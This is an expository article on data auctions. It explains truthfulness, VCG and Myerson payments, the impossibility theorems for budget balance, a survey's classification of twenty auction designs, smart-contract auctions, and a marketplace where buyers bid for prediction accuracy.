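# Selling data by auction: formats, guarantees and trade-offs

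## Data as a good, and what an auction can guarantee

A data auction collects bids from people who want a dataset, people who can supply one, or both, and uses the bids to determine who gets which data and who pays what. The goods on sale range from raw records to query results and trained models. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) traces research on selling information back to 1986, when the economists Admati and Pfleiderer modelled a market in which traders buy information from a monopolist. Economists already had a theory of auctions by then, but they had built it mostly for goods such as paintings, which only one bidder can take home. Much of that theory carries over to data, but some of it gives odd results. For example, the most efficient auction of a dataset can earn its seller nothing.

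### Why data is hard to price

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a barrel of oil, and non-rival if it does not. A file of transaction records is non-rival because its holder can copy it at almost no cost and sell it again. Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, add that sellers trade data under different licences, so two copies of one file may not be the same product.

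The price of a rival good has to match demand to a limited supply. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (2026) notes that the usual condition, that the amounts all buyers take must add up to the available stock, has no counterpart for data. In the paper's example, one of n buyers has a budget of 2, the others have budgets of 1.9 each, and every buyer values the dataset at exactly its budget. A seller with a single unit would ask 2. If the seller can copy the dataset, asking 2 still earns 2, while asking 1.9 earns 1.9n, or 190 from a hundred buyers.

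Costs are also a poor guide to pricing. Collecting and cleaning a dataset may be expensive, but another copy costs almost nothing to make, and competition tends to push prices towards that cost. Zhang and colleagues note that sellers then cannot recover what they spent up front.

A dataset's value also depends on what data the buyer already has. Both *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (2026) and *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) measure this value by how much the data reduces the buyer's uncertainty about a quantity the buyer wants to predict. If that uncertainty is a normal distribution with variance 1, and each record measures the quantity with independent normal noise, also with variance 1, then the variance remaining after k records is 1/(k + 1). The first record reduces the variance by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12, while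 an exact copy of a record the buyer already has does not reduce it at all. A firm considering transaction logs and mobility data about the same customers therefore cannot value either until it knows whether it will get the other.

Buyers also often cannot judge data before using it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) restates the paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962: a buyer cannot assess information until it has it, and by then has no need to pay. The paper concludes that efficient pricing is impossible, which seems too strong. A buyer who cares only about average outcomes can still bid the data's expected value, though that estimate may be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a check of six data brokers that worked with Facebook's advertising system, in which more than 40% of the attributes on sale were inaccurate. Bidders may therefore misjudge the data even when an auction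 gives them a reason to report what they believe.

### Four properties, in symbols

Suppose a group of participants faces a set of possible outcomes, where an outcome x fixes who gets which data. Participant i attaches a value vᵢ(x) to it. For a seller the value is negative: a cost of 6 is a value of −6. Participant i also pays pᵢ to the auctioneer, with pᵢ negative for anyone who receives money, and ends up with the utility

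uᵢ = vᵢ(x) − pᵢ.

Economists call this form quasi-linear. It implies that participants' wealth does not change how much they want the data, and that they do not care what others pay. Here bᵢ is participant i's report, b₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports, and x(b) and p(b) are the outcome and payments that the auction computes from all the reports.

An auction is truthful, or incentive compatible, if an honest report is a participant's best strategy. In the strong version this holds whatever the others do:

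vᵢ(x(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(x(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ), for every vᵢ, bᵢ and b₋ᵢ.

Honesty is then a dominant strategy. In the weaker Bayes–Nash version, the inequality holds only on average over the others' possible values, and only if the others are also honest.

Individual rationality means that nobody does worse than by staying out:

uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

An auction's guarantees differ in when they hold. An ex post guarantee holds after the event, for every combination of values. An ex interim guarantee holds in expectation for a participant who knows its own value but not the others', and an ex ante guarantee holds only in expectation before anyone has learned any values.

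An auction is weakly budget balanced if the auctioneer collects at least as much from buyers as it pays to sellers (Σᵢ pᵢ ≥ 0), and strongly budget balanced if the two amounts are equal (Σᵢ pᵢ = 0). Budget feasibility is a separate condition, which holds if a buyer with a fixed budget B never pays more than B in total.

Social welfare is the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost,

W(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ(x),

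and an auction is efficient if it picks the outcome with the highest W. Payments drop out of W because they only move money around.

These definitions follow the textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), which also explains why theorists spend so much time on one-shot auctions with honest bids. If bidders in a complicated auction have settled on equilibrium strategies, a designer can instead ask them for their true values, play those strategies on their behalf, and reach the same outcome. By this revelation principle, an impossibility result for truthful auctions covers auctions of every other format, including those with many rounds. In practice, though, bidders may not want to disclose everything, and the auctioneer takes on all the computation.

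### Payment rules that make honesty pay

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Let m be the highest bid among a bidder's rivals. The bidder faces a price of m whatever it bids, so its bid determines only whether it buys. It wants to buy when its value is above m, and bidding its value ensures that it buys in exactly those cases.

The same argument applies to auctions with several winners, as long as each bidder either wins or loses and a better bid never turns a win into a loss. With the other bids fixed, each bidder has a threshold, called the critical value, at which it just starts to win. If winners pay their thresholds and losers pay nothing, bidders cannot change the prices they face, so bidding honestly is a dominant strategy. In a reverse auction, where sellers bid to supply data, each winner receives its threshold, which is the highest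 price it could have asked and still won. If two sellers ask 6 and 9 and the buyer needs only one of them, the first wins and receives 9.

Data sellers can also offer more than a yes or a no, for instance a noisy version of a dataset to low bidders and a clean one to high bidders. Let x(b) be the share of the full quality that a bid b obtains, and suppose that a higher bid never gets less. The Myerson payment, named after the economist Roger Myerson, is

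p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

A bidder with value v that bids b instead of v loses utility equal to ∫ (x(z) − x(b)) dz, taken from b to v. Because x never falls as bids rise, this loss is never negative, whether the bidder bids below its value or above it. Suppose bids from 4 up to 8 get half the quality, and bids of 8 or more get all of it. A bidder with value 10 that bids 10 pays ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6, so its utility is 10 − 6 = 4. If it bid 5, it would get half the quality and pay ½ × 4 = 2, for a utility of 5 − 2 = 3.

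The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, drops the restriction to one private number per bidder. The auctioneer picks the outcome y that maximises total reported value and charges each participant the loss it imposes on the others:

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(y),

where W₋ᵢ is the best total that the others could reach if i were absent. Substituting this into the utility formula gives

uᵢ = vᵢ(y) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(y) − W₋ᵢ.

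Participant i cannot influence the last term. The other terms add up to total welfare, counted with i's true value, and the auctioneer maximises this sum when i reports honestly. The second-price auction is the special case of this mechanism with one indivisible object.

VCG is always truthful and efficient in this setting. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give extra conditions for the other two properties. Nobody is worse off for taking part if removing a participant never opens up new outcomes, and if nobody places a negative value on an outcome that the others could reach without them. A firm that loses customers when its competitor buys a dataset places such a negative value on that sale. The mechanism never loses money if removing any one participant never hurts the rest. Buyers who want copies of the same file meet this condition, but a seller does not, because without the seller there is nothing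 to buy.

Truthfulness in this sense also means only that a bidder can't gain by misreporting alone, so bidders may still gain by colluding. In an example from the same textbook, two residents value a new road at 200 and 100, while an opponent values blocking it at 250. VCG builds the road and charges the two residents 150 and 50. If each overstates their value by 50, the road is still built, but they pay 100 and 0.

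### One dataset, three buyers

Three buyers value a dataset at 10, 8 and 3. Copies cost nothing, and the seller has already paid to assemble the data. Three ways of selling it give the following results.

| Rule | Who gets the data | Each pays | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, unlimited copies | All three | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Posted price of 8 | The buyers at 10 and 8 | 8 | 18 | 16 |
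| One copy, second-price auction | The buyer at 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

VCG gives every buyer a copy, which is efficient. One buyer's copy does not deprive anyone else, so no buyer imposes a loss on the others, and every payment is zero. More generally, any truthful auction that serves every buyer whatever they bid must charge each buyer a price that does not depend on that buyer's own bid. If the buyer's value might be as low as zero, individual rationality requires that the price be no more than zero.

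To earn anything, then, the seller has to turn somebody away. One method is to limit the number of copies, as if data were a rival good. Selling one copy at the second-highest bid earns 8, and selling two at the third-highest bid earns 6. The posted price yields more revenue and welfare than selling a single copy, but it excludes a buyer who would have gained 3 without making anyone else worse off. It is also truthful, because no bid affects the price.

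The seller has to know that 8 is the right price to post. If it instead takes that price from the bids and charges it to everyone, the buyer with value 8 has a reason to bid less. A seller that doesn't know demand could quote each buyer the price that would earn the most from the other two. The buyer with value 10 then faces a price of 8 and buys, the buyer with value 8 faces 10 and does not, and the buyer with value 3 faces 8 and does not. Bidding honestly is again a dominant strategy, but with only three buyers, not knowing demand cuts revenue from 16 to 8.

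Revenue here affects whether the data gets assembled at all, as well as how the parties split the gains. If assembling the data had cost 12, the project would have left society 9 better off under free copying, but a seller who expected revenue of 0, or of 8, would not have started it.

### One buyer, one seller

Now suppose the seller has a cost that only the seller knows, such as the labour of preparing the data or the harm of exposing it. If a buyer values the data at 10 and the seller's cost is 6, trade creates a gain of 4, so the trade takes place under VCG. The buyer pays 6, the cost that their presence imposes on the seller. The seller receives 10, the value that their presence brings to the buyer, which leaves the auctioneer with a shortfall of 4.

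In general, VCG gives each side the entire gain from trade, so together they receive twice what the trade creates. Splitting the difference at a price of 8 would make the buyer's payment equal the seller's receipt, but the buyer would then have a reason to misreport, since claiming a value of 7 would lower the price to 6.5.

Copying enlarges the gap. If the three buyers from before face a seller whose one-time private cost of preparing the data is 12, the sale goes ahead under VCG because their combined value of 21 exceeds that cost, and the seller receives 21. The buyers at 8 and 3 pay nothing, because the sale would still go ahead if either one dropped out. The buyer at 10 pays 1, because the other two buyers' combined value of 11 is 1 short of the cost. The buyers' total payment of 1 leaves a deficit of 20.

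Two theorems show that a cleverer payment rule would not fix VCG. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a buyer and a seller who are both free to walk away cannot always trade efficiently without an outside subsidy. The Green–Laffont theorem, which also goes back to work by Hurwicz and Walker, does not depend on participants being free to walk away. It shows that an efficient auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy cannot always return exactly the money it collects.

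| | Myerson–Satterthwaite | Green–Laffont |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One seller, one buyer, one indivisible object | Two or more participants and a joint decision |
| Utility | Quasi-linear and risk-neutral | Quasi-linear |
| Private values | Independent, with continuous positive densities on two intervals whose interiors overlap | No probabilities, but a rich enough set of possible values |
| Honesty | Bayes–Nash equilibrium | Dominant strategy |
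| Participation | Ex interim individual rationality | No condition |
| Money | No outside subsidy | Payments sum to exactly zero for every set of reports |
| Efficiency | Trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's | The welfare-maximising decision for every set of reports |

The proof of the first theorem uses the same integral as the Myerson payment. If honest reporting is an equilibrium, the trading rule fixes each side's expected gain up to a constant. Let F₁ be the distribution of the seller's cost, with highest value b₁, and F₂ that of the buyer's value, with lowest value a₂. Under efficient trade, the expected gains of the highest-cost seller and the lowest-value buyer must add up to minus the integral of F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) from a₂ to b₁. That sum is negative, so at least one of the two expects to lose by taking part. The integral from a₂ to b₁ is also the smallest subsidy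 that would get both to take part. With cost and value uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy is 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from trade. VCG's deficit of 4 in the example also equalled the whole gain.

The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that without positive densities it can fail. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is truthful, voluntary, balanced and efficient. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop quasi-linear utility and find that efficient trade becomes possible in some cases, for example when utilities do not respond too strongly to private information. For data, the assumption that the two intervals overlap matters most. If everybody knows that another copy costs the seller nothing, the seller's interval shrinks to a point and the theorem no longer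 applies. A price of zero then has all four properties, as in the first row of the three-buyer table.

The Green–Laffont result builds on Laffont and Green (1977), *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, which showed that the only efficient mechanisms with dominant strategies are those of Theodore Groves. These are VCG plus a fee for each participant that depends only on the other participants' reports. The proof relied on a very large set of possible preferences, and Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to smaller sets, including all convex ones. Such a mechanism can therefore always balance its budget only if the fees cancel VCG's imbalance for every combination of reports.

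Suppose the buyer's value is 10 or 4 and the seller's cost is 6 or 2. VCG's deficit is 4 when the reports are 10 and 6, 2 when they are 4 and 2, 8 when they are 10 and 2, and 0 when they are 4 and 6. To keep reports truthful, a fee charged to the buyer can depend only on the seller's report, and a fee charged to the seller only on the buyer's, so there are four fees to set. Covering the deficit exactly in the first two cases requires the four fees to total 6, while the last two cases require the same fees to total 8, so no fees cover it exactly in all four. If values and costs can lie anywhere in intervals that contain these numbers, the only truthful and efficient payments are VCG payments plus fees of this kind.

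Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, study when exact budget balance is possible for a group choosing the level of a public good. With two participants, it is impossible whenever each report can change the efficient level. With three or more, it is possible for one family of quadratic valuations, and they conjecture that no other nontrivial case exists.

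The theorem often appears in a stronger form. Shoham and Leyton-Brown state it for weak budget balance, and *Data Sharing Markets* (Rasouli and Jordan, 2021) repeats that version, which holds only with a participation condition. In the example with values 10 and 6, if the auctioneer charges the seller a fee equal to the buyer's reported value, honesty is still a dominant strategy, trade is still efficient, and the auctioneer makes 6. But the seller would refuse to take part, because they would give up the data for nothing. Myerson–Satterthwaite is therefore the more relevant of the two theorems for a marketplace whose users can leave and whose operator may keep a profit.

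If Bayes–Nash honesty is enough, a designer can still have any two of efficiency, weak budget balance and ex interim individual rationality. The mechanism of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet keeps efficiency and exact balance by basing payments on expected rather than reported values, but once they know their own values, some participants will expect to lose. Giving up efficiency may sacrifice less. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the best mechanism trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which preserves 27/32 of the possible gains. A price fixed in advance needs even less information from the traders. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that such a price can preserve at least half the possible gains, provided the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

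An intermediary can also settle accounts by adjusting the quality of data, because it can degrade one copy at almost no cost without affecting anyone else's. Rasouli and Jordan use quality as a kind of money. The intermediary adds noise to absorb a surplus and improves the data to cover a deficit. Since improving data may be expensive, in one version the intermediary adds some noise to everyone's data at the start and removes part of it for those it owes. The resulting welfare can fall short of the optimum by as much as VCG's budget imbalance. That may be tolerable where the imbalance is small, but in a trade between one buyer and one seller the imbalance equals the entire gain from trade.

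## How data auctions are classified

Zhang and colleagues compare twenty auction designs in their survey, including Rasouli and Jordan's mechanism, in which data quality serves as a kind of money. They sort the designs under eight labels and list the properties each one achieves. The table counts the designs under each label that they credit with truthfulness, individual rationality, budget balance and maximum welfare.

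| Label | Designs | Truthful | Individually rational | Budget balanced | Maximises welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1, plus 1 "revenue/welfare" |
| Myersonian | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 "revenue/welfare" |
| Knapsack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decentralized | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep-learning-powered | 2 | 2, approximately | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iterative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
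| Double | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, one approximately |

The labels refer to different features of an auction and some of the entries are imprecise, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these counts that double auctions achieve everything and sequential auctions nothing.

### What the labels refer to

"Double" describes who bids, while "sequential" and "iterative" describe when bidding happens. A seller who auctions access to weather records on Monday and again on Tuesday is running a sequential auction, and a buyer may bid low on Monday in the hope of a lower price on Tuesday. An iterative auction involves only one sale, in which the auctioneer announces provisional terms, collects bids, revises the terms and repeats this until the bids settle.

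"VCG" refers to a payment rule together with the goal of maximum welfare. "Myersonian" is looser: it covers designs that borrow Myerson's payment formula as well as designs that borrow his method for maximising revenue. That method replaces each bidder's value v with a "virtual value". If the seller believes that v comes from a distribution F with density f, the virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

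When a bidder with value zero pays nothing, a truthful auction's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the bidders it serves, so a seller maximising revenue turns away anyone whose virtual value is negative. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a bidder with value v has virtual value φ(v) = 2v − 10, and a seller with unlimited copies should charge everyone 5, for an expected revenue of 2.5 per buyer. VCG would give the data to every bidder for free. The prices differ because the two auctions serve different bidders. When each bidder has one private number, VCG payments are the Myerson payments for the welfare-maximising allocation.

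"Knapsack" refers to the allocation problem. Bidder i wants wᵢ units of something and values them at vᵢ, and the auctioneer has W units. The auctioneer must choose the set of winners with the highest total value whose combined demand fits within W. This problem is NP-hard, so finding the exact optimum can take impractically long with many bidders. Files can be copied without limit, so a knapsack auction for data needs some other scarce resource. In one of the two designs in the survey, that resource is the buyer's budget. The other design reverses the problem and selects the cheapest group of sellers that reaches a required accuracy.

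A "decentralized" auction runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can alter it. An auction is "deep-learning-powered" if the designer found its rules by training neural networks that turn bids into allocations and payments.

One mechanism can therefore carry several labels. Rasouli and Jordan's double auction, for example, is built on VCG. *Integration of Blockchain and Auction Models* (2021), a survey of auctions on blockchains, includes an iterative double auction for pricing data that fits three of the eight labels. Reverse auctions have no label of their own. Sellers bid to supply data in seven of the twenty designs, but Zhang and colleagues spread these over five labels, so anyone who wants to buy data by auction has to look in most of the table. Some formats are missing from the table. *Seller-directed Descending Price Auction*,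 for example, proposes an approximately incentive-compatible data auction for blockchains in which the price starts high and falls.

### Five questions that separate the designs

A useful way to classify data auctions is by who bids, how many rounds or sales there are, what is allocated, how payments are set, and who holds private information. Six designs from the survey show how much these features vary. Ghosh and Roth's design is for buying private data from individuals, and An and colleagues' is for buying readings from smartphone owners. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar's is for selling predictions from models trained on pooled data, while Fernandez's is for selling one dataset to a stream of buyers. Cao, Chen and Liu's design coordinates data sellers, collectors and users. Cai and colleagues' matches sellers with buyers, some of whom have conflicting interests.

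| Design | Label in the survey | Who bids | Rounds or sales | What it allocates | Payments | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Roth | VCG | Sellers | One round | Loss of privacy | VCG | Sellers' cost of losing privacy |
| Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar | Myersonian | Buyers | One bid per buyer | Accuracy of a prediction | Myerson formula | Buyers' value for accuracy |
| An and colleagues | Decentralized | Sellers | One round | Data-collection tasks | Critical values | Sellers' costs |
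| Fernandez | Sequential | Buyers | Many sales | Access to a dataset | Prices learned from past bids | Buyers' values |
| Cao, Chen and Liu | Iterative | Sellers, collectors and users | Many rounds, one sale | Amounts of data | Rules announced by the auctioneer | Everyone's values and costs |
| Cai and colleagues | Double | Buyers and sellers | One round | Matches between buyers and sellers | Critical values | Buyers' values and sellers' costs |

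The last column matters most for interpreting the word "truthful". In the marketplace of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, only the buyers bid, and the sellers receive shares of the revenue. Truthfulness there applies only to buyers' reports of their values, not to the cost of supplying the data. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, it applies to the sellers' reports of their costs, but not to the analyst who buys the data. The survey uses the same word for both. Getting honest reports from both sides is harder, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows.

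Private information can also be more than a single number. Wang and colleagues' design, one of the three VCG entries, lets each buyer report which firms it competes with, how many of them may also get the data before it becomes worthless, and what it is worth otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also describe work by Mehta and colleagues that falls outside all eight labels. Its buyers privately know their ideal record and how quickly a record's value to them falls as it differs more from that ideal. Myerson's formula does not apply because it requires one number per bidder.

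### Entries that need care

One of the four budget-balance entries probably refers to budget feasibility instead. It belongs to a knapsack auction in which an analyst buys answers from people who each insist on a certain level of privacy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the knapsack's capacity is the analyst's budget, and they use the term "budget feasibility" for a related auction of location data.

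A budget-feasible auction must keep its payments within the budget, and these can exceed the sellers' asking prices. Suppose the budget is 10 and three sellers ask 6, 5 and 4 for data that would contribute 7, 5 and 4 to the accuracy of the result. The best affordable choice is the first and third sellers, whose asking prices add up to 10. But a truthful auction pays each winner their critical value, the highest price they could have asked and still won. The first seller would lose by asking more than 6, while the third could have asked 5 and still won, alongside the second. The payments are therefore 6 and 5, a total of 11. Keeping payments within the budget usually means buying less data.

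Four entries list "revenue maximization/welfare maximization", but one auction can rarely do both. For example, giving free copies to the three buyers who value a dataset at 10, 8 and 3 maximises welfare but earns nothing. At least one of the four entries, a study of buyers who affect each other, has two separate mechanisms, one using VCG to maximise welfare and the other using virtual values to maximise revenue.

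Zhang and colleagues credit only Rasouli and Jordan's design with all four properties without qualification, although using noise to balance the budget can reduce welfare somewhat. The iterative auction of Cao, Chen and Liu also does well in their classification, but its welfare result assumes that participants treat the announced prices as fixed. A large buyer who noticed that its own bids moved the price could gain by understating its demand.

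The blanks need to be read just as carefully. One of the two sequential entries concerns unused data allowances on mobile-phone plans. These are a rival good, since two people cannot use up the same megabyte, so the entry has little bearing on selling datasets. The other is Fernandez's set of defences against strategic bidding, which he supported with a user study and simulations. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of its performance lacks theoretical guarantees, but that does not mean it fails.

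In another case the missing property follows from the payment rule. The survey lists truthfulness but not individual rationality for the marketplace of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar. An honest buyer who pays by Myerson's formula ends up with a utility of

v·x(v) − p(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz,

which is never negative, so honest buyers cannot lose by taking part.

### Auctions run by smart contracts

A broker who runs a second-price auction and sees bids of 10 and 8 can invent a bid of 9.90, which raises the winner's payment from 8 to 9.90, and keep the extra 1.90. Both decentralized entries in the survey replace the broker with a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that executes automatically when its conditions are met. Anyone can inspect the contract's rules, which cannot be changed secretly during the auction.

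In the system that An and colleagues published in 2019, a buyer posts the places where it wants readings, the reliability it needs at each, and a set of deadlines. Because everything on a public blockchain is visible, each seller first submits a hash instead of its bid. The hash is a short code computed from the seller's account, its bid and a random number, and nobody can feasibly work out the bid from it. After the bidding deadline, the seller reveals the bid and the random number, and the smart contract recomputes the hash. If the hashes do not match, the seller loses its deposit.

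The contract then picks winners one at a time, each time taking the seller who adds the most reliability per unit of money asked, until it has met every requirement. To price a winner, it reruns the selection without that seller and pays the highest ask that would still have won in some round. Suppose one location needs a reliability of 0.9, and three sellers offer 0.9 for 12, 0.6 for 10 and 0.6 for 14. The first seller wins. Without it, the contract would choose the second seller and then the third. The first seller would beat the second by asking less than 10 × 0.9/0.6 = 15. Once the second had won, only 0.3 would be missing, and the first seller would need to ask less than 14 to beat the third. It therefore receives the higher of these two limits, 15.

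Zhang and colleagues attribute the auction's truthfulness to these critical payments and to the rule that a winner who lowers its ask still wins. In a trial on a simulated network, a seller with a cost of 13 received 23 for any ask up to 23 and nothing for a higher ask. The argument also assumes that the contract already knows each seller's reliability. The system keeps reliability scores in a registry, so cost is the number that sellers might try to misreport for gain.

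A matching hash on the blockchain proves that a seller did not change its bid after seeing the others, but not that a bid of 12 is the seller's real cost. The payment rule gives the seller a reason to bid its real cost, and it would work equally well on an honest broker's computer. A contract that paid each winner its own bid would run just as reliably, but sellers would bid above their costs.

Deposits have limits too, because a small one may not deter a seller from bidding in its own auction. In a second-price sale of one copy to the three buyers, the seller could use two extra accounts to seal bids of 9 and 12. After the buyers had revealed bids of 10, 8 and 3, it could reveal the 9 and abandon the 12. The price would rise from 8 to 9, so the seller would profit unless the deposit on the abandoned bid was at least 1.

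*Anti-collusion data auction mechanism based on smart contract* (Xiong and Xiong, 2021) addresses collusion between buyers to keep prices down. According to the survey, the smart contract determines the highest bid and the winner, and stores the true valuations of the seller and the buyers on the blockchain, where nobody can tamper with them. Zhang and colleagues accept that this prevents collusion. It is hard to see how it could do so in general, because the contract receives only the valuations that people choose to submit. Suppose three buyers value a single copy at 10, 8 and 3, and the first pays the second a bribe of 2 to bid zero. The price then drops from 8 to 3, and the blockchain stores the false bid of zero alongside the bids of 10 and 3.

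In *Formalization and Verification of Data Auction Mechanism Based on Smart Contract*, Du, Fei and colleagues (2023) checked a design of this type with software that explores how a protocol can behave. They modelled the messages among five participants and confirmed five properties: the system never gets stuck, data arrives, it arrives correctly, it stays secure, and participants do not collude. They attribute the absence of collusion to encryption of the basic information. Encryption can keep bidders from coordinating through the auction system, but they could still collude outside it, for example by phone.

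A contract also has trouble verifying the data itself. In An and colleagues' system, the buyer must put up the money before it receives the decryption keys, and a seller gets paid only after sending its keys. This protects each side from the other walking away, but a seller could still encrypt made-up readings. *BlockMarkchain* (Ehteram, Toghani and Maddah-Ali, 2020) lets a buyer dispute a purchase by proving to the contract that the data is invalid, and the dishonest party forfeits its deposit to the other. This works only if someone can prove that the data is wrong.

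Often nobody can verify the information being sold, for instance when a medical company buys experts' opinions on scans whose true diagnosis is unknown. For such cases, *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) combines a smart contract with peer prediction, a family of methods that score each report by comparing it with other people's reports. The contract can make the resulting payments, but the scoring rule creates the incentive to give an honest opinion.

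## Buyers bid for accuracy: the marketplace of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar

Shops' minute-by-minute counts of visitors might help a logistics company forecast demand for its stock. The company can't tell in advance which shops' counts will help, so it has no sensible way to bid on any of them, but it knows what a bad forecast costs. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) therefore propose that buyers bid for accuracy. In their example, the company offers $1,000 for each percentage point by which the data improves its forecast.

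The buyer brings a prediction task, such as forecasting demand, along with its own record of past demand. The marketplace operator trains a model on the sellers' data, tests it on part of the record held back from training, and charges for the improvement in accuracy. The buyer receives predictions and never sees the data, so it can't pass on copies. This also largely avoids Arrow's paradox, because the buyer doesn't have to judge the data before paying for it. But the buyer has to give the operator its own records and trust the operator's measurements.

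Each buyer has a single private value, μ, for a unit of accuracy gain, so a gain of G is worth μ·G to it. The operator can choose an accuracy scale that makes this proportionality reasonable. For instance, in a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, guessing is right half the time, so the scale should start at 50%.

### What a bid buys

The operator sets a price p before the buyer arrives, and the buyer bids b. If b is at least p, the operator trains the model on clean data. If b is lower, the operator first degrades all the data, and does so more heavily the further b falls below p. For numerical data, Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding random noise in proportion to p − b. For binary data, they suggest keeping each entry with probability b/p and replacing the rest with zeros.

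If G(b) is the accuracy gain that a bid of b obtains, the buyer pays the Myerson payment

b·G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz.

Suppose clean data would improve a forecast by 10 points, the price is 4, and the gain rises in proportion to the bid until the bid reaches 4. Each unit of the bid then buys 2.5 points. A buyer whose true value is 3 per point has these options:

| Bid | Accuracy gain | Value to the buyer | Payment | Utility |
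|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A buyer does best by bidding what a point is actually worth to them. Any bid above 4 has the same result as a bid of 4, so a buyer pays at most 20 for the 10 points, or 2 per point. The "price" of 4 is the bid at which the marketplace stops degrading the data.

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy as long as a higher bid never lowers the accuracy gain. Agarwal and colleagues also prove the converse: without this condition, no payment rule can make honest bidding the best strategy. Suppose a bid of 2 gained 8 points of accuracy and a bid of 3 gained only 6. A buyer who values each point at 3 would bid honestly only if the lower bid cost at least 6 more than the higher one, and a buyer who values each point at 2 would do so only if it cost at most 4 more, so no prices can make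 both honest. Adding noise to the data for lower bids reduces accuracy on average, but a noisier dataset can do better by luck on a small test set, so the condition may fail in a particular sale.

The guarantee also covers only the bid. Agarwal and colleagues assume that buyers do not tamper with their prediction tasks. A buyer that scrambled some of its test records could reduce the measured gain, and therefore its bill, while still getting useful forecasts.

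Degrading the data wastes welfare. The buyer in the example gets 7.5 points when it could have had all 10 at no extra cost to anyone, and it valued the missing 2.5 points at 7.5 in total. A price of zero would avoid the waste but raise no revenue, as with VCG.

It is less clear that degrading the data is good for revenue. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge Myerson's result that a single take-it-or-leave-it price is optimal when buyers differ in only one number, but reply that their buyers also differ in their tasks. If some buyers need only the first dataset and others only the second, the seller should indeed charge a different price for each, but degrading everything according to one price does not do that either. In the example, the buyer gets and pays what it would on average if the operator drew a take-it-or-leave-it price at random between 0 and 4 per point. The best price in that range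 earns at least as much as the average. With a single buyer whose value is 3, an all-or-nothing price of 3 per point earns 30, while the degrading rule earns 11.25, or 15 if the operator sets p at 3. Degrading can beat a single all-or-nothing price only if noise harms some buyers' tasks more than others'.

*The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) uses a later version of the model that does not degrade the data. A buyer gets all the data if it bids at least the announced price, and nothing otherwise. Winning buyers pay the price multiplied by their accuracy gain, and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy.

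### Learning the price

The operator does not know the buyers' values, so it must learn a good price from their bids. Agarwal and colleagues use a standard method called multiplicative weights. The operator lists candidate prices and gives each a weight of 1. For each new buyer, it draws one of these prices at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After the buyer bids, the operator calculates what each candidate price would have earned from that bid, and raises its weight by a percentage that increases with those earnings.

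Suppose the candidate prices are 2, 3 and 4, and a buyer bids 3 per point for up to 10 points. Under the degrading rule above, these prices would earn 10, 15 and 11.25. If no bid can exceed 5, every buyer would pay less than 50, so the operator divides each figure by 50 to get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.225. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.02, 1.03 and 1.0225. After a hundred identical buyers, the operator would draw the best price, 3, about 54% of the time.

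Agarwal and colleagues measure the method by its learning regret, which is the revenue lost relative to the best fixed price in hindsight. With accuracy gains on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected regret per buyer after N buyers is at most

C·B·√(log(B·L·√N)/N),

where B is the highest possible bid, L limits how quickly revenue can change with the price, and C is a constant. The bound shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), so going from 100 buyers to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 7. It does not depend on the number of datasets, and it holds for any sequence of buyers, however unfavourable.

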